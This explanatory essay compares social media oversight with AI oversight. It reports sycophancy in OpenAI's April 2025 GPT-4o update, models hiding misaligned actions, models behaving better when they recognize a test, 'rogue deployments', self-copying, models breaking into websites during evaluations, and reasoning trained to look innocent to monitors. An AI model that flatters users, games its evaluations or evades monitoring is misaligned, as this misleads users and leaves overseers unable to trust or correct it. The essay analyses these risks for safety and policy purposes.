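Another option is to keep some research out of court. US law already protects certain hospital safety reports to encourage staff to record mistakes. Similar protection for platforms would remove much of the deterrent, but a broad version would also have kept the most useful exhibits from the 2026 juries. A narrower law could protect only studies that the company published promptly, and give no protection to false public statements or to a failure to fix what a study found. Required surveys seem like a better first step, because they produce evidence without keeping any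 out of court.

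## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had no feed, no publishers competing for reach and, at the time, no ads. If it still failed in the way Facebook's ranking did, the likely cause is that in both cases a company trained a system on users' reactions and then used similar reactions to decide what to launch.

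### How user approval entered the training

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI then trains it on examples of good answers and, after that, by reinforcement learning. In this last stage the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff choose how much each one counts, much as they choose the weights in a ranking formula:

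$$\text{reward} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times \text{signal}_i$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

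Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Each change moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval.

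| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Any one | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.560 |
| Three together | 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.680 |

Any one change leaves the candid answer well ahead, so separate tests find nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer wins and training pushes the model toward it. (A user really did ask about such a café, as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential.")

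### Good test results and a bad feeling

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees.

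OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before users see a model, also looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm, so a model that agrees too readily with an ordinary user would pass them.

In the last check, a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model, and some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place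 outside the formal test, but people at the company would still have identified the problem before the launch.

OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test had liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call." The decision is understandable, since managers had data from real users in favor of release and only the impressions of a few colleagues against it. But the A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured whether the model pleased users, which training had already rewarded. Facebook had the same problem when it used MSI both to rank posts and to judge experiments.

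A suitable test had been available since 2022, when Anthropic, a rival company, developed one. In their 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

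### What the rollback restored

Users complained as soon as HH came out. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." This is plausible, since users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them later, and a short test mostly captures the first reaction. It may also be that the average user kept liking HH and the people who complained online were unusual. OpenAI has not published the data that would settle this, such as how ratings and return visits changed over those few days.

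OpenAI restored an update from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as "more balanced" but which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI therefore removed the worst version within days but left the milder GG in place, and kept GPT-4o as the default until August.

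### Return visits as a goal

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among researchers, who cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before HH. A Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), which appears on a blog as Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), described the method. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better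 than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. They also raised daily use, which staff could follow on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump." Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them.

OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also said it watches whether they return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This resembles YouTube's old argument that people who watched more were happier with what they found. Return visits probably track usefulness for someone who wants help with spreadsheets. They are a much worse measure for someone who has stopped seeing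 friends and talks to ChatGPT all evening, because that person also comes back every day. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition.

The pressure to raise usage continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, with Google gaining ground, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and cited a top position on LM Arena as an example of what he wanted.

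OpenAI may not have repeated the mistake. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The same signal can be harmless at a low weight, as in the café example. But outsiders can't see the weight, and Altman's memo gave staff a reason to increase it.

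### What OpenAI promised to change

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over faults in a model's behavior, such as deception or sycophancy, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

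OpenAI did adopt the tests. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety testing, included a sycophancy score, which fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In October the company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI would stop a launch that users liked because of a bad score. HH was that kind of case. GPT-5 scored well, so its release does not show what OpenAI would have done with a model that scored badly.

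Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. The child advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and wanted the old model back, so Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it each day, but some of them described it as a companion they loved, according to Fortune (2026). Asking its most devoted users what they wanted would not have revealed a problem, just as YouTube could not use its surveys to flag flat-earth videos.

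### Estimating how many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed different signs of serious trouble in their conversations. The table applies those percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
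|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The message figure for suicide also includes signs that are less explicit than those counted in the user figure. With 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, the same rates would mean 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others, though the rates may have changed since.

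OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like, had clinicians review them, and used them to analyze a sample of real conversations. It warned that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 2 in every 10,000 users, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

These figures are easier to interpret than Meta's prevalence because they count people as well as messages. But they don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Many people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already ill. OpenAI gave no rates for the spring, so nobody can use the October figures to check whether HH or GG made things worse.

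OpenAI reported that, after its latest changes, GPT-5 gave answers that fell short of the company's guidelines 65–80% less often. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39–52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Neither result measures how users fared afterwards.

### Does flattery harm people?

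The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, including the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with the chatbot. He died two weeks before the release of HH, which is another reason not to treat that update as the whole problem. Cases like these can show that ChatGPT responded terribly to someone in danger, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

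The best study of OpenAI's own users was done in late 2024, before the update. The company and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. A humanlike voice made no difference to people's emotional well-being, although the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse.

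Experiments on flattery are stronger evidence of cause, although they measure much milder effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use that model again.

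This last result is the most relevant to HH because it suggests that A/B tests based on ratings and return visits will tend to favor models that give worse advice. The experiments measured what people intended to do soon after a conversation, so they can't show whether months of flattery change how people live.

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, up from 20,000 two months earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

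Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the ad tests started. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she did not consider ads immoral, but expected them to give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but gradually abandoned those commitments as its advertising business grew. She thinks ChatGPT could be worse, because people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs.

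OpenAI requires ads to be clearly labeled, appear below the answer and have no influence on its content. The company also has a principle against optimizing engagement solely to generate ad revenue. According to Communicate Online, OpenAI says that its advertising system is separate from the model that writes answers, and that the company puts user trust above revenue when the two conflict. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them.

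Hitzig expected the first ads to follow the rules, so results from the first six weeks don't resolve her concern about later ads. Separating the ads from the answers prevents the most obvious abuse, a chatbot that recommends whatever its advertisers sell, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking, since each conversation is another chance to show an ad. The word "solely" weakens the principle on engagement, because OpenAI already has another reason to want people back every day.

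The GPT-4o episode supports part of Hitzig's argument but complicates it. Return visits influenced the choice of HH nine months before ChatGPT had any ads, when OpenAI depended on subscriptions and investors, so banning ads would not have prevented that choice. Advertising is also still a minor source of money for OpenAI. It brings in a billion dollars a year, less than $1 per weekly user, while Meta earns around $60 per user. If OpenAI's figure moves toward Meta's, launching a less engaging model will cost it much more revenue.

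Hitzig proposed charging businesses that automate work with AI a fee to subsidize free access for everyone else. If OpenAI keeps the ads, she wants a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how it uses conversations for targeting. This would give people outside the company a veto, which the Model Behavior team lacked in April 2025, but a board with authority only over advertising data could not have blocked HH.

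### What is different about a chatbot

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, points out that a chatbot lacks Facebook's separate layers for hosting, ranking and recommending posts, because a single model writes the content, chooses what to show and suggests what to discuss next. Facebook could cut the angry reaction's weight to zero without changing the rest of its formula, but OpenAI had no equivalent setting for flattery in a finished model. It could add instructions, train the model again or go back to an older model that was worse at math.

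Reversing an update is more effective for a chatbot than for Facebook's feed in one respect. Publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's new formula, and some would have kept their new habits for a while even if Facebook had restored the old formula. ChatGPT's answers come from the model, so restoring an earlier version also restores its earlier behavior.

The update's sycophancy was also unusually easy to see. Anyone could ask ChatGPT about a silly business idea and post a screenshot of the reply, whereas Facebook users could not see which posts the ranking had left out. This is probably the main reason OpenAI acted within days, while Facebook took more than a year to stop rewarding angry reactions.

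But users exposed only flattery that was obvious in a single answer. The worst conversations went on for weeks with nobody else present to report them, and OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation rather than signs of distress. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other executives had received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. An A/B test would probably have counted these people as satisfied users.

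## How far the comparison with advanced AI systems holds

ChatGPT's sycophantic update failed in much the same way as Facebook's feed, but it was one update to one chatbot. AI developers now also run agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* describes many of the challenges of safe AI as ones that integrity workers have faced for years. If that is right, AI developers could be about to repeat the platforms' mistakes. The argument for expecting this has roughly four steps:

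1. Platforms and AI developers both train systems to raise proxies for goals they can't measure directly.
2. The people who oversee those systems see them mainly through metrics the company chooses.
3. Those people lack the authority to stop a launch.
4. Platforms with these features left known harms in place for years, so AI developers probably will too.

Some writers instead compare AI and social media as businesses. *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, for example, lists five attributes that the two share, including advertising and surveillance. This comparison fits chatbots better than it fits an agent working inside an AI company. The argument about oversight could apply to both chatbots and agents, but it depends on how AI developers behave and how similar their systems are to a social media feed.

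### Proxies in AI training

A model trained on reward signals can learn to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about a new version of its model Claude, has a section on the risk of "Goodharting". Anthropic has also reported that Claude was willing to take misaligned actions, meaning ones its developers would object to, to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions hid what they were doing.

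But some AI scores track their goals much better than clicks track satisfaction. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a programming task can come with tests that the code must pass. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good results on safety benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Goodhart's law may therefore be a bigger problem for safety than for ability, which would let models become more capable faster than developers learn to measure their safety.

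### Who chooses the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these risks comes from the companies. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also decided it should have rated the weapons risk higher in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

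Anthropic had Claude review part of the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that the company had fully redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of its maker's assessment of it, but Meta's enforcement reports contained nothing comparable.

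Outside reviewers have still found problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found that Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

By the autumn METR had much better access, but Anthropic limited what METR could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded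 that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that disagreement without the redacted evidence.

Overseers of AI systems depend heavily on evidence the developer selects, though Anthropic discloses more than Meta did and lets some outsiders see more than it publishes.

### Who can stop a release

AI companies have sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes delaying the company's Mythos model in a list of costly safety decisions (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases over safety concerns.

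Anthropic also decided not to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is weaker evidence of a safety veto than it seems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that Model 2 may be too dangerous to release, but also that Anthropic may have specialized it for internal work or may not want to help its rivals.

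A platform's ranking change does most of its harm after launch, but an AI agent can also do damage before release, inside the company that built it, for example by sabotaging safety research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. Reviewing a model only when it is about to be released would be too late to prevent damage inside the company.

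The companies also write their own limits and can change them. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticized Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change, saying Anthropic needs the flexibility. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

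Mowshowitz expects companies to ignore or rewrite a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold applies. He thinks recent release decisions have been good. His view is somewhat reassuring, but it implies that safety still depends on executives' judgment, much as it did at Facebook. Because leaders chose to delay in these cases, the cases don't show what happens when safety staff want a delay and leaders do not.

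Employees who lose that kind of argument can resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in 2026 over advertising. Outsiders learn from a resignation that an informed person is worried, but they rarely get data they can check, and the company loses a critic.

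California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes it safer for some employees to speak up without resigning. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, and the danger must involve a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer worried about a chatbot's flattery would have to rely on other laws.

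### Models that can recognize a test

Facebook's ranking formula gave a post the same score whether or not integrity staff were watching. People, not the software, planned Meta's cleanup of the scam ads that Japanese regulators would find. A recent language model, by contrast, can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations in its August report and warns that it may be more common than the company believes.

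Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes and behaves normally in the rest. If it recognizes a share $r$ of the tests, then

$$\text{measured rate of misbehavior} = (1 - r) \times \text{true rate}$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. Running more tests reduces the random error in that estimate but doesn't bring it closer to 1%. The gap could be largest for the most serious harms, because a scenario in which a model can seize a power plant probably looks more artificial than one in which it can skip a tedious step.

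Anthropic's case rests largely on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of its other conclusions would fail if this claim were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognize. Recognizing a test would not by itself show that a model was plotting against the people running it.

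Integrity teams never had to consider whether a ranking model was behaving well only for an audit. Their experience with spammers and scammers, who change their behavior when they expect a check, is a closer comparison to advanced AI. It is a reason to monitor an AI system's behavior in real use as well as its test results.

### Rare catastrophes and changes nobody can undo

Platforms could learn by trial and error. Facebook could lower the weight its ranking gave to the angry reaction, measure misinformation over billions of views, and adjust the weight again. AI developers can reduce flattery or bad medical advice the same way, but they cannot use this method for a catastrophe that has never happened and would be unacceptable even once.

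A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). After a million tasks without an incident, the rate could therefore be three in a million, which would mean 30 incidents a month for a company that runs 10 million tasks a month.

Developers can study smaller incidents instead, if they notice them. Mowshowitz points out that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that in three known cases a model broke into a real website. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. If its staff had checked a random 1% of those runs, they would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of the three. Random sampling works well for measuring how common hate speech is but poorly for finding events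 this rare, so developers need automated monitors that check nearly everything.

Some AI failures would also be hard to reverse. A company can restore an old ranking formula, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. But Anthropic considers dangers such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company or tampering with its successors' training data. Restoring the previous version would fix neither. Facebook's habit of removing restrictions and restoring them after trouble started would be a bad policy for risks like these.

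### Tools that platforms did not have

AI developers also have some large advantages. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Facebook could see that a politician's posts had become angrier, but not the reasoning behind the change. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks on the company's internal agents, including signals from inside the model, reviews by other models, automated investigations and human responders.

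AI developers can also repeat a situation almost exactly, whereas nobody can rerun the weeks before January 6, 2021 with Facebook's emergency measures left on. They can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one instruction and see whether its behavior changes. They can also test whether an agent cheats in a simulated company before giving it access to a real one. Unlike platforms' A/B tests, which used real users, these tests could reveal problems before anyone gets hurt.

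Part of this advantage may be temporary. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

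Training can make this worse. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving the same way. The reasoning would then be less useful for monitoring the model, as Goodhart's law predicts when a measure becomes a target. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed cases in which its training had put this kind of pressure on models' reasoning.

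### Doubts about the comparison

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, from the Abundance Institute, which favors lighter regulation, calls much of the alarm about AI a "technopanic" but accepts that AI can pose real threats. Skeptics can point out that the evidence of harm from social media is often weak. In a 2019 study of more than 350,000 teenagers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued that research does not support the claim that social media caused an epidemic of mental illness. Facebook's 2020 feed experiments found no significant change in polarization.

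This is a strong objection to the claim that social media ruined a generation and AI will do the same. It is a weaker objection to the argument about oversight, which needs only specific failures. Meta recommended teenagers to groomers and earned billions from ads that its staff considered likely scams, whatever Instagram's average effect on mood. But if the average harm was small, executives who hesitated to act on weak evidence look more reasonable, and copying their approach to oversight looks less harmful.

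Another problem is that these cases became public mainly through leaks and lawsuits, which mostly reveal failures. A fault that an integrity team fixed quickly would rarely lead to a whistleblower or a trial, so the known cases can show how oversight fails but not how often. YouTube's demotions are a partial exception.

Political lessons may not transfer well either. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* warns that the social media era's disputes over speech remain unresolved, and that regulating content could destroy bipartisan agreement on AI. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) notes that AI companies already face accusations of political bias like those made against platforms. But rules about whether an agent can disable its monitors would avoid most of that dispute.

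### What integrity practitioners propose

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, thinks AI developers could save years by learning from platforms. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), she recommends putting specialists such as child development experts on the teams that build products, instead of consulting them only during testing. She also wants companies to plan for safety from the start, publish test results, including failures, prepare for unexpected harms and involve the people most likely to suffer from them. But she acknowledges that AI agents pursue goals and could escape human control, which adds risks that platforms did not face.

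In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, propose something closer to an appeals system. They want chatbot users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply, and reach a person in severe cases. They also want companies to bring in more human experts during wars and disasters. They criticize OpenAI for a mental health council whose members all came from North America, except for one Briton, although people in more than 150 countries could use its products. Facebook had the same problem in Myanmar, where it lacked local knowledge. Carozza and Nossel praise Meta for accepting outside oversight, which is to be expected because they help provide it.

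The former Meta employee writing for Forum AI compares the AI industry to social media in about 2010, with internal safety teams in place but few outside institutions to check them. The essay calls for independent evaluators who use standards written by experts in each subject. Forum AI does such evaluations, so it would benefit from this. The essay also describes a platform method that transfers poorly to chatbots. Integrity teams often caught misinformation by how quickly it spread, but a private conversation with a chatbot produces no reshares to track.

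AI is also changing integrity work. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 trust and safety experts on subjects such as scams and election integrity. The experts expected AI to help attackers outpace existing defenses at first, and later to give defenders better tools.

Most of these proposals concern chatbots and their users, so they are less helpful for deciding how to oversee an agent that writes a company's code.

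### Which practices are worth copying?

Coverage checks have the best support. Facebook's average accuracy could mask poor performance in a language that nobody at the company could read, and AI developers have had similar gaps. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models, according to The Next Web. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

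*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test in which outsiders also found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. Much of the work went into estimating what share of the agents' activity the system monitored at all. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

If a monitor covers 80% of activity and catches 95% of the incidents there, it catches 76% of all incidents, assuming they are equally common everywhere. But a model that could detect where nobody was watching might misbehave mostly there, so the least monitored area matters more than average coverage. Coverage checks would be less valuable if repeated searches found that unmonitored areas were small and no more dangerous than the rest.

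Examples from both industries support independent measurement. Outside researchers found that YouTube's cut in conspiracy recommendations partly reversed, and METR found the counting error in Anthropic's survey. But Cotra, who works at METR and was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to focus mainly on verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. Outside tests would add little if they kept matching the companies' private results, and they could mislead people if developers trained models to pass them.

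The value of an outside audit depends on who controls the auditor. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than those for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to block, although it redacted nothing.

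Those reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." That criticism shows some independence from the company. But METR admits that in its study of four companies it let participants withdraw silently and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. It said its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such decisions.

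Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges seems right about authority but too dismissive of the information METR has produced. Meta's settlement auditor, by contrast, will have a legal agreement behind it, but its reports may stay secret. Audits would deserve much less trust if a serious incident came from something the auditors had seen and approved.

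Power to delay a launch is harder to evaluate. Facebook's condition on MSI fixes and OpenAI's decision to ignore its testers both suggest that safety staff need more than the right to complain. But YouTube's executives demoted borderline videos without any such veto, because they had already decided the problem mattered. A veto could do little good if companies responded by keeping more models for internal use, or if safety staff often blocked releases that later proved harmless. For agents, the power would need to cover internal use as well as public launches. Anthropic has a review process for internal use. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

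Surveys of affected people can reveal some problems with AI systems but not others. Instagram's survey found unwanted advances in private messages that its prevalence figures missed, and chatbot users could similarly report bad advice or growing dependence. But people who enjoy flattery will say they are satisfied, so developers would also need to ask about sleep, friendships and decisions made after a conversation, and compare the answers with those of people who use the chatbot less or not at all. If a model quietly sabotages research, there may be nobody to ask. The closest substitute is a survey of the staff who work with it, but Anthropic's February survey was too small and badly worded to establish much.
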